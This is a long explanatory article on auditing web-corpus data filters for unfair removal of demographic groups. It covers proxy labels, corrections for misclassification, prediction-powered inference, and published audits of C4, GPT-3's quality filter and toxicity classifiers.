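Suppose a team at an AI company wants to infer the sexual orientation of the authors of 10 million pages, each by a different person, to find out whether its quality filter treats gay people's writing unfairly. Suppose also that 5% of the authors are gay, lesbian or bisexual. A classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. (All these figures are invented, and the classifier is probably better than any real one would be on ordinary web pages.)

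| | Authors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,500,000 | 950,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 1,350,000 |

The file could expose 400,000 people and would misdescribe 950,000 others, so about 70% of the flags would be wrong. The team would also miss 100,000 of the people it was looking for.

The team should first ask whether it needs these labels. It wants to know how the filter behaves, and it can find that out without knowing anything about these 10 million people. This is also the main legal obstacle in the EU, where Article 4a does not allow the processing if synthetic or anonymised data would be effective. The team should then ask what evidence of sexual orientation the pages contain, since most will contain none, and who could obtain the file. The answers to all these questions count against going ahead.

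A safer test would use pairs of invented blog posts. In one version a man writes about a holiday with his wife, and in the other, the same holiday with his husband. If the filter gives the second version lower scores across several hundred pairs, it is reacting to the mention of a same-sex partner. The team labels no real person and can publish all its materials.

The invented posts may differ from what gay people actually write, so the team could also invite LGBTQ+ bloggers to contribute pages and agree to this one use of them. A few hundred volunteers would be enough to reveal a large difference if the team compares their pages with others of similar length and topic. The volunteers could also point out problems the team had not thought to test. Andrus and Villeneuve cite researchers who recommend this kind of direct engagement with queer people's experiences instead of pursuing ever more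 accurate labels.

Finally, the team could count pages that contain terms such as "lesbian" before and after filtering, and keep only the totals. Some practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed used proxies as a similar rough signal, and treated a large gap as a reason to investigate further.

None of these methods would reveal the share of the 10 million pages that gay people wrote, but the team does not need that figure to decide whether to change the filter.

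## Measuring a proxy's errors and correcting the count

In the invented audit of sexual orientation, about 70% of the classifier's flags were wrong. That was easy to calculate because the example supplied the error rates. For a real corpus, an auditor has to measure those rates by comparing the proxy's labels with more accurate ones on a sample of pages.

### Drawing the sample and finding the right answers

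The auditor draws pages at random from the finished corpus, after all filtering and deduplication, because those are the pages the count will cover. Labellers then decide which group each author belongs to, without seeing the proxy's answer. These pages should not be used to build the proxy. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call using the same labelled data to build a proxy and measure its errors "double-dipping", and show that it makes margins of error too narrow. Rewriting a language model's prompt until the model does well on the labelled pages is likely to have a similar effect.

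Finding the correct labels for a sample is harder than drawing it, because labellers who read a page are often guessing too. If they rely on the same cues as the proxy, they will share its mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is. In the Dutch Twitter game, the word-based classifier was right about the sex of 69% of users but agreed with the players' majority on 74%. An auditor who treated the majority's guesses as the truth would have reported 74% as the classifier's accuracy.

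An author's own statement is a better source, but the proxy may rely on the same statement. Wang and colleagues collected training data from Twitter profiles containing phrases such as "26 y/o dude". They labelled each person from the phrase, then replaced the revealing word with a placeholder so that their model had to use other evidence. An auditor could do the same with the retired nurse's "at seventy-one I heal slowly". This tests the proxy only on people who state their age, so the auditor could also ask the owners of a random sample of sites. Some owners will not answer, though, and they may differ from those who do.

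If guessing is unavoidable, a few precautions help. Wang and colleagues gave each profile in their multilingual test set to three workers, screened the workers with questions the researchers had already answered, and let them answer "don't know". They kept a label only if at least two workers agreed on it, which left 4,732 of a possible 6,400 or so profiles. This rule removes careless answers, but it also removes difficult profiles, so a proxy will probably seem more accurate on the remaining profiles than it would on the full set.

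### Why a rare group is overcounted

With both sets of labels, the auditor can build a table of right and wrong assignments. The table below shows the expected counts for a corpus of a million pages if a group wrote 1% of them and the proxy had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the group | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| By others | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
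| All | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the first row (8,000 of 10,000) and specificity from the second (940,500 of 990,000). Precision comes from the first column, where 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged pages, or 14%, are by the group. The proxy is right about 95% of the pages, but it makes the group's share look like 5.75%, nearly six times the true 1%. The group is so small that a 5% error rate on everyone else's pages produces about six times as many flags as the group's own pages do.

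Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the proxy. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula, in which s is the group's true share:

precision = sensitivity × s / [sensitivity × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)]

If the group had written 20% of the pages instead of 1%, the same proxy would have a precision of 80%. A published precision figure is therefore a poor guide to the proxy's precision on a corpus where the group wrote a different share of the pages.

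### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows the proxy's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the apparent share to the true one. The flagged pages consist of the group's pages that the proxy finds and other people's pages that it flags by mistake:

apparent share = sensitivity × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)

Collecting the terms that contain s gives:

apparent share = s × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

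Solving for s gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0075 / 0.75, which is the correct 1%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for one that flags the group's pages at the same rate as other pages. When it is 0, the formula is undefined.

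The correction is exact only if the error rates are exact. The table shows how the estimate changes when the auditor gets one of the rates slightly wrong.

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 (correct) | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 2.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.9% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in sensitivity barely changes it. When a group is rare, the auditor should therefore put most of their effort into measuring false alarms.

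A negative share is impossible, so getting one means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed count, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A proxy with a specificity of 0.94 would flag at least 6% of the pages even if the group had written none of them, but this one flagged 5.75%. An auditor who knew only that the sensitivity was 0.80 could conclude that the specificity was at least 0.9425 and that the true share was between 0% and 7.2%.

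### Sampling error in the validation set

The error rates come from a sample, so they have their own margins of error. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had measured the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The correction would have given 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1% if two had.

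When the error rates are estimates, the variance of the corrected share has three parts:

variance = [ a(1 − a)/n + s² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

Here a is the apparent share among n pages, s is the corrected share, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of validation pages written by the group and by others. Running the proxy on more pages shrinks only the first part of the variance. In the HIV example, about four fifths of the variance comes from the 32 people used to measure specificity.

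Some widely used methods leave this uncertainty out. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several ways to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected share, and most of them treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval includes the uncertainty in both, but performs poorly for other reasons.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an improved interval for a closely related problem, in which a language model marks answers as correct or incorrect and people check a sample of its marks. In simulations with 200 checked answers, the improved 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the model's marks alone almost never did.

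Lee and colleagues also ask when the correction is worth using, since people who can check the model's labels could label a random sample themselves. With a random sample of 2,500 pages, the margin of error for a 1% group is about 0.4 percentage points either way. Using the same 2,500 labels to estimate the proxy's error rates and correct its count over a million pages gives a wider margin, about 1.2 points.

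By their formula, if a proxy's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the validation sample is large, both must be at least 85% to avoid this for a group that wrote half the pages, and at least 99% for a group that wrote 1% of them. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. On an easier set of comparisons, even a small model was accurate enough.

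### Error rates from somewhere else

The correction is more attractive if someone else has already measured the proxy's errors on a large labelled collection. The proxy must make mistakes at the same rate in that collection as in the one being counted, though the group's share can differ. That is doubtful for a proxy tested on tweets and used on web pages. Pages include product lists, song lyrics and translations, which may cause false positives that were rare on Twitter. In C4, for example, the Twitter dialect classifier was least reliable where its scores were highest.

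The same problem arises when an auditor compares two corpora. Suppose the group wrote 1% of each, but the proxy's specificity is 0.95 on the first and 0.94 on the second, which contains more lyrics. The proxy flags 6.74% of the second corpus. If the auditor corrects both counts with the error rates from the first corpus, the group's estimated share of the second is 2.3%, more than twice its share of the first.

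Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction divides any such mismatch by J, so a weaker proxy produces a larger error. In the two-corpus case, J is 0.75, so the mismatch of one percentage point becomes an error of 1.3 points. With a J of 0.2, the error would be about 5 points.

Fiedler found large mismatches even within one subject. A language model marked two other models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In the worst of these tests, using one set of error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each thing being compared before relying on shared error rates. For corpora, that means labelling some pages from each one.

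Imana and colleagues give similar advice about inferring race. They used records of 100,000 North Carolina voters to test a common method that combines a person's surname with census figures for their address. Half of the people it labelled Black were not Black. That proportion depends on who lives in the state as well as on the method, so they tell other auditors to measure it again for their own location.

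### Pages that nobody can label

Labellers will mark many pages "unknown". Leaving these out of the validation table usually makes the proxy look more accurate than it is, because the proxy tends to make more errors on pages that people find hard to label.

Suppose labellers can identify 40% of the group's pages. The proxy finds 80% of these but only 30% of the rest, which contain fewer cues. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.50, but the validation table gives 0.80 because it includes only the group pages that labellers could identify. If the specificity is 0.95 throughout and the group wrote 1% of the pages, the proxy flags 5.45% of the corpus. Correcting that figure with a sensitivity of 0.80 gives a share of 0.6%, which is two fifths too low.

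More labels of the same kind will not fix this. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of getting a label depends on what the label would be, every method they consider gives biased results, including counting the human labels. The auditor could instead choose a random subset of the unknown pages and try to label them by recovering the original HTML or writing to the site's owner. If some remain unknown, the auditor can report a range, from the result if none of them belong to the group to the result if all of them do.

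Records that the proxy labels "unknown" cause a similar problem. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. They guessed each applicant's race from the racial make-up of the neighbourhood and accepted a guess only if its probability exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the unclassified share from 6.5% to 63%. It also tended to make the estimated gaps in approval rates between racial groups less accurate, because a high threshold keeps only people in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone is of one race, and they are not typical of their group.

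### What can be proved without labels

Sometimes an auditor has only probabilities, with no individual labels. Chen and colleagues use a small example to show how turning probabilities into labels can mislead. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people of race A and 30 of race B, and a poor one has 30 of race A and 70 of race B. A bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for race A and 30% for race B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

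Weighting people by their probabilities, as in the surname example, recovers the correct gap, but only because the bank treats A and B alike within each neighbourhood. If the bank also favoured race A within neighbourhoods, weighting would miss that part of the gap. On the real mortgage data, thresholding overestimated the gaps and weighting underestimated them.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that this problem is general. If one dataset links a proxy to people's group and another links the proxy to an outcome, the two datasets usually aren't enough to determine how the outcome differs between groups, even with unlimited data, but they do determine the smallest and largest differences that fit both.

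In a simple case, such a bound takes only arithmetic. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether people aged 65 or over write about health more often than younger people. The corpus has 500 pages from a blogging platform for retired people and 500 from a general one. Each platform has published the share of its pages that older users write. The auditor can see each page's topic but not whether an older user wrote it.

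| Platform | Pages | By people 65+ | About health | About health and by people 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For retired people | 500 | 450 | 300 | 250 to 300 |
| General | 500 | 50 | 100 | 0 to 50 |
| Both | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 250 to 350 |

On the platform for retired people, younger users wrote only 50 pages, so older users must have written at least 250 of the 300 health pages. On the general platform, older users wrote 50 pages, and anywhere from none to all of them could be about health. Across both platforms, between 50% and 70% of older people's pages are about health. Younger people wrote the remaining health pages, so between 10% and 30% of their pages are about health. The gap between the groups is therefore between 20 and 60 percentage points.

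Labelling everyone by platform would give a single gap of 40 points, and weighting by probability would give 32, but neither figure shows how uncertain it is. The range shows the uncertainty, and it still shows that older people write about health more often in this corpus, provided that the platforms' figures are right.

The range can also be too wide to be useful. If the auditor knew only the totals in the bottom row, older people's health pages could number anywhere from 0 to 400, and the auditor couldn't tell even the direction of the gap. Kallus and colleagues found narrow ranges when they used genetic data as a proxy for race in a study of drug doses, but wide ones when they used income and location in a study of mortgages. Most clues on web pages are probably more like income than genetic data, so they would probably give wide ranges too.

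### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which researchers introduced in 2023, starts with a model's labels for the whole corpus and uses a small random sample of human labels to measure how far off they are. For a group's share, Song and colleagues' version of the formula amounts to:

estimate = share the model flags in the unlabelled pages + (share people assign to the group in the sample − share the model flags in the sample)

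In the example corpus, the proxy flags 5.75% of all pages. In a random sample of 2,500, people assign 25 pages (1.00%) to the group and the proxy flags 144 (5.76%). The corrected estimate is 5.75 + 1.00 − 5.76, or 0.99%. The human labels correct the proxy's average error, so the proxy does not have to be accurate. However, the sample must come from the same population as the rest of the corpus, because labels from a collection with a different share of the group would bias the estimate.

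An inaccurate model can still make the estimate less precise. Song and colleagues show that when the labelled sample is a small part of the corpus, the method is more precise than human labels alone only if the variance of the model's labels is less than twice their covariance with the true labels. Here the variance is 0.054 and twice the covariance is 0.015, so the method is less precise. A tuned version called PPI++ gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. The best weight here is about 0.14, where a weight of 0 uses only the human labels and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

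The table compares five ways to use 2,500 human labels on the example corpus. The margins are approximate and assume that people can label every page correctly.

| Method | Estimate of the 1% share |
|---|---|
| Count the human labels in a random sample | ±0.39 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.15 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | ±0.87 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | ±0.37 points |
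| Label 1,000 flagged and 1,500 unflagged pages | ±0.25 points |

The last method uses the proxy to choose which pages people read. Readers would find that about 139 of the 1,000 flagged pages and 3 of the 1,500 unflagged ones are by the group. The auditor then weights the two rates by the flagged and unflagged shares of the corpus, which gives 5.75% × 13.9% + 94.25% × 0.2%, or about 1%. The three unflagged pages by the group account for almost a fifth of this estimate, so the auditor should check them with particular care. One mistaken label among them would shift the estimate by about 0.06 percentage points.

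*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea to several models with different costs. The method chooses which models to run on each item and collects more human labels where the models' answers leave the most uncertainty.

The tuned version helps more with large groups and accurate proxies. For a 1% group and the proxy in the example, it makes an estimate from 2,500 human labels about as precise as one from 2,800 labels without the proxy. If women wrote 40% of a corpus and a proxy identified them with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the same 2,500 labels would be about as informative as 6,800. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software to calculate in advance how many human labels a study needs.

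With very few human labels, tuning can make the estimate worse, because the auditor must use the same labels both to judge the model and to estimate the share. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that PPI++ is guaranteed to do at least as well as human labels alone only when samples are large. In one of their illustrations, no method was consistently best with 20 labels, but with 50, PPI++ was best across the range of model accuracy they considered plausible.

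In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses tested. The researchers got false findings about 10% of the time when they used 100 human labels alone, and 30% to 40% of the time when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections reduced false findings to the expected level but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

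Baumann and colleagues could also produce a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, just by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. An auditor who tries several prompts and reports only one could do this by accident. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt before starting and report every combination they try.

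## Testing whether data filters remove some groups more than others

An auditor who can't estimate how much of a corpus people over 65 wrote may still be able to test whether a filter removes their pages more often than other people's. Like the filter tests in AboutMe, this test compares only removal rates, so it doesn't need each group's true share of the corpus. If only 5% of older authors' pages mention their age, those pages may be enough, as long as the filter removes them at the same rate as the other 95%.

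The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of pages as they are just before the filter.
2. Label each page with the proxy, and keep that label even if the filter later deletes some of the page's paragraphs.
3. Run the filter and count the pages that survive in each group.
4. Divide the group's removal rate by everyone else's.

Suppose the proxy labels 1,000 pages as written by older people and 20,000 as written by others, and the filter leaves 700 and 16,000. The removal rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 1.5.

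For strict filters, the ratio of survival rates is more informative than the ratio of removal rates. If a filter removes 95% of a group's pages and 90% of everyone else's, the removal ratio is only 1.06, but the group's pages are half as likely to survive. Many current filters are this strict. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the full DCLM-Baseline process kept 2.1% of the text in a sample of Common Crawl. If a process removes 97.9% of everyone else's text, the removal ratio can't exceed 1.02, even if the process removes everything the group wrote.

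### The banned-word list in C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether a word filter removed some groups' text from C4 more than others'. The builders of C4 had removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, first compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs, but also "sex". Dodge and colleagues recreated the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions. They labelled each page with the Twitter dialect classifier, according to the vocabulary that scored highest.

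| Highest-scoring vocabulary | Pages removed | Ratio to white |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 6.8 |
| Hispanic | 32% | 5.2 |
| Other | 7.2% | 1.2 |
| White | 6.2% | 1.0 |

However, the list explains little of the scarcity of AAL in C4. Pages with the African American label make up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and they would make up only about 0.11% if the list had removed them at the same rate as pages with the white label.

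Dodge and colleagues also searched for mentions of 22 kinds of identity. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", were most strongly associated with removal. In a small sample of removed pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

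Page length may explain some of the differences in removal rates between groups. Based on the published totals, removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and kept pages about 430. A single listed word is enough to remove a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. If one group writes longer pages than another, the filter will remove a larger share of its pages even if both groups use the listed words at the same rate. Auditors can separate the effects of page length and word use by comparing pages of similar length.

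### School newspapers and a copy of GPT-3's filter

Quality filters are harder to examine because they give each page a score based on thousands of word patterns. For GPT-3, a 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference text from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a copy of this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference text.

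They applied the copy to 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit this purpose because they are a single genre with authors from all over the country. The researchers matched each school to official data on the school, its ZIP code (a US postal area) and its county. They then estimated how each characteristic related to a school's average score, holding the others constant.

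| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 points |
| 17 points more adults with a degree | +1 point |
| Home values twice as high | +1 point |
| Four times as many students | +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each difference is modest on the 0-to-100 scale, but they add up. The estimates imply a gap of about 12 points between a school in an urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000, and an otherwise similar school in a rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. However, all the characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

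The students' topics mattered more. Compared with opinion articles about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which would penalize personal accounts such as a retired nurse's blog post about her knee.

These results describe places, so they can't be applied directly to individual writers. Suppose a school in a well-educated area scores 10 points higher than one in a poorly educated area. The children of graduates may write in a style that the filter scores highly. Or the first school may pay a teacher to edit the newspaper, in which case a student whose parents left school at sixteen would score as highly as her classmates. The ZIP code figures would be the same in both cases. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that teachers probably shape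 some articles, and that one ZIP code can contain schools with very different resources.

The study still supports a claim about communities, because a filter that keeps high-scoring pages will tend to keep more text from wealthy urban areas. The researchers compared average scores rather than removal rates, so their results don't show how much more, which depends on the cut-off.

### Filters tested in 2026

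In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, taken from a 2024 crawl. They used the names of people with a Wikidata entry as their proxy, so the results concern well-known people mentioned on the pages, not the people who wrote them. The table combines their figures for Western people and people from former colonies.

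| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.3 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.9 |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.9 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 0.8 |
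| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 0.7 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically increase women's under-representation. They set the quality filters aside because those filters do not reliably detect harm. But measuring who remains in the corpus requires counting every removal, whatever its purpose. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. C4's word list alone would lower that to 21.2%, while the stricter quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. A pipeline with both kinds of filter could therefore increase women's share even though its toxicity filter removes women three times as often.

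Some of the gap also comes from removing pornography. The most common occupation among the Western women whom the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. Other removals look like mistakes. One of the five Hatebase terms that matched most often was "married to", which is common in ordinary biographies.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) is another audit, covering four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are programs that check the inputs and outputs of a model already in use. C4's word list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 76.8% and 48.5%. Dolma's classifier flagged sentences mentioning these last two groups at similar rates (20.5% and 23.0%). The guardrails showed gaps similar to those of C4's list. Llama Guard, for example,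 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

These percentages are far higher than the 2% to 4% that the same word list removed in the earlier test, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only from sentences that at least one filter had flagged. This method can show a gap between groups even when the word list flags both at the same rate. Suppose the list flags 10 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags 10 other sentences about the first group but only 3 others about the second. The word list then accounts for 10 of 20 flagged sentences (50%) about the first group and 10 of 13 (77%) about the second.

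The published figures also don't quite fit this description. The four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%, but they would add up to 100% or more if at least one filter had flagged each sentence. The audit is good evidence that filters disagree about what to remove, but it doesn't establish how much more often they remove one group than another from a corpus.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged, including one about how doctors examine warts. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the percentage is probably lower for flagged sentences in general. The result is still a sign that some removals have little to do with harm.

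Developers already run similar tests by subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a widely used set of rules, at its standard settings, removed a lot of good technical text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), the developers estimated each rule's precision on a sample, dropped five rules and loosened three. One of the loosened rules had rejected pages with many symbols, including pages of formulas. The same procedure would work for groups of authors if the developers had a suitable proxy. An outside auditor often can't run it because most recent technical reports do not release their filters, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 reports.

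### How label errors hide a gap

Errors in the proxy matter less for this test than for estimating a group's share, but they can still ruin it. Suppose a filter really removes 30% of a group's pages and 20% of everyone else's. An auditor uses the proxy from the earlier example of a group that wrote 1% of a corpus, where only 14% of the flagged pages were really by the group. The removal rate among flagged pages is then:

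0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × 20% = 21.4%

Almost all the unflagged pages are by other people, so the filter removes about 20% of them. The auditor measures a ratio of 1.07 when the true ratio is 1.5, and may well conclude that the filter is fair.

If the auditor knows the proxy's precision, she can reverse the calculation:

(21.4% − 0.86 × 20%) / 0.14 = 30%

Dividing by 0.14 multiplies any error by about seven, so a measured rate one percentage point too high would make the corrected rate about seven points too high. The correction also assumes that the filter removes wrongly flagged pages at the same 20% rate as other people's pages. That is doubtful for the dialect classifier, because its false positives include lists of artists' names.

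### How a shared cue exaggerates a gap

The opposite error occurs when the proxy and the filter depend on the same feature of the text. In an invented example, the proxy assigns every page with unusual spelling to the group. The filter removes 60% of pages with unusual spelling and 15% of the rest, whoever wrote them.

| | Unusual spelling | Standard spelling | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pages by the group | 200 | 800 | 240 (24%) |
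| 10,000 pages by others | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,950 (19.5%) |

The true ratio is 24 to 19.5, or 1.2. But the auditor compares pages with unusual spelling to all other pages and gets 60 to 15, a ratio of 4.

This probably affected the C4 result. The banned list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and that word is also likely to raise a page's African American score. The one word may therefore have caused some pages to be both labelled African American and removed. The result is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, though. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to detect AAL grammar, and found that every feature they tracked was less frequent in C4 with the word list than without it. An auditor could check further by masking the listed words before the classifier labels the pages.

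Correlations between filter scores and model performance can mislead in a similar way. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang for *SLAyiNG*. A model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting sentences with terms that scored low on Dolma's quality filter, but toxicity scores had no significant relationship with its performance. Veloso and colleagues suggest that quality filters may have removed this slang from the training data. But a rare word could get a low quality score and be hard to predict even if the filter had removed nothing.

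A paired test doesn't need author labels. The auditor runs the filter on two versions of the same text, one in AAL and one in standard English, and compares the scores. Yang (2026) used such pairs in *The Dialect Tax* to study language models rather than filters. In 93.0% of the pairs, the models' predictions of what came next were less certain for the AAL version. Some quality filters remove text that is hard for a small language model to predict, so they may well penalise AAL too. A paired test on those filters would show whether they do, but not how many web pages are affected.

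### Spam, abuse and consent

Defenders of filters usually argue that the web contains a lot of spam and abuse, and that a higher removal rate for some groups may reflect what other people write about them. For example, pornographic sites use the word "lesbian" heavily, and removing their pages doesn't remove anything written by lesbian authors. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list did remove many texts that reinforced stereotypes of AAL speakers.

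Auditors can account for differences in how much pornography each set of pages contains by comparing removal rates among acceptable pages only. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pages that mention lesbians are pornographic, compared with 50 of 1,000 other pages. A filter that removes 90% of pornographic pages and 10% of acceptable ones would remove 58% of the first set and 14% of the second. The first set's removal rate is 4.1 times the second's, but an acceptable page has the same chance of removal in both. If the rates for acceptable pages differed, the amount of pornography in each set would not explain that difference.

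The defence also depends on how well a filter detects harmful text. Veloso and colleagues tested Dolma's hate-speech classifier on 790 sentences with queer slang, half of them harmful. It flagged only 29% of the harmful sentences and about 6% of the harmless ones. The quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested were no substitute for harm filters. The one based on Wikipedia kept over 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

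High quality scores don't necessarily mean good writing either. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of reliable and unreliable news sites. Across 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to invite personal stories.

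Mohri and colleagues found that filtering improved models when computing power was limited, either because the models were small or because they had little training. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered Common Crawl than on any of five filtered versions. But the researchers estimate that for a full-size crawl of 240 trillion tokens, reaching that point might take about 10^30 operations, far more than developers use today. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models produced abuse. Developers therefore still have good reason to filter, but the results weaken the assumption that every page they remove would have done harm.

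Some authors may also be glad to be left out. Few people agreed to have a company train a model on their web pages, and the nurse might not want her operation in a corpus. On this view, filters protect a group more when they remove more of its text.

But filters select pages without regard to whether their authors want them used. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. The filter kept this text and presumably removed other pages whose authors would have been happy to contribute.

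It would be better to handle consent first, by removing the pages of everyone who objects, and then test the filter on the rest. Some groups may object more often than others, so the auditor should report those removals separately from the filter's.

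## What group counts can and cannot show about fairness

Suppose an audit finds that people aged 65 or over wrote 6% of a web corpus. A critic might cite that figure to argue that older people's share is too small, that the corpus demeans them, that a model trained on it will serve them badly, or that the developer treated them unfairly. The figure is direct evidence only about the share, and judging whether the share is too small requires a benchmark.

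### Four claims and the labels they need

| Claim | Labels and other evidence it needs | What is out of reach for web text |
|---|---|---|
| The group's share is too small | Author labels for a random sample, and a reference population | The group of most authors, especially their race or sexual orientation |
| Its depiction is demeaning | Labels for the people a passage is about, and readers' judgments of the passage | People whose group the text never mentions |
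| A model will serve it worse | The group of each test user or the dialect of each test question, and the right answers | All of it, since a corpus contains no model errors |
| The developer treated it unfairly | Author labels for pages before and after each filter, and the reasons for each choice | The group of most authors, and filters that companies keep private |

Web text offers the most evidence about depiction, because a passage that demeans a group usually names it. Without using information about authors, Díaz and colleagues found that C4 links old age with dementia. Someone still has to judge whether such a link is demeaning, and readers may disagree. A group's share of authors doesn't show how a corpus depicts that group. For example, retired people could write a fifth of a corpus while younger authors write all its jokes about pensioners.

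Whether a developer acted unfairly depends on what it did and what it could have done instead. The 6% could result from a filter that removed older authors' pages, or from an even-handed selection of pages from a web where older people rarely publish.

### Choosing a reference population

Suppose the corpus comes from a country of 10 million people with two languages, and contains only pages in the language that older residents are more likely to speak. The last column of the table shows the corpus share of 6% divided by older people's share of each population.

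| Reference population | People | Aged 65+ | Share aged 65+ | Corpus share divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Internet users | 8,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 15% | 0.4 |
| Speakers of the language | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.24 |
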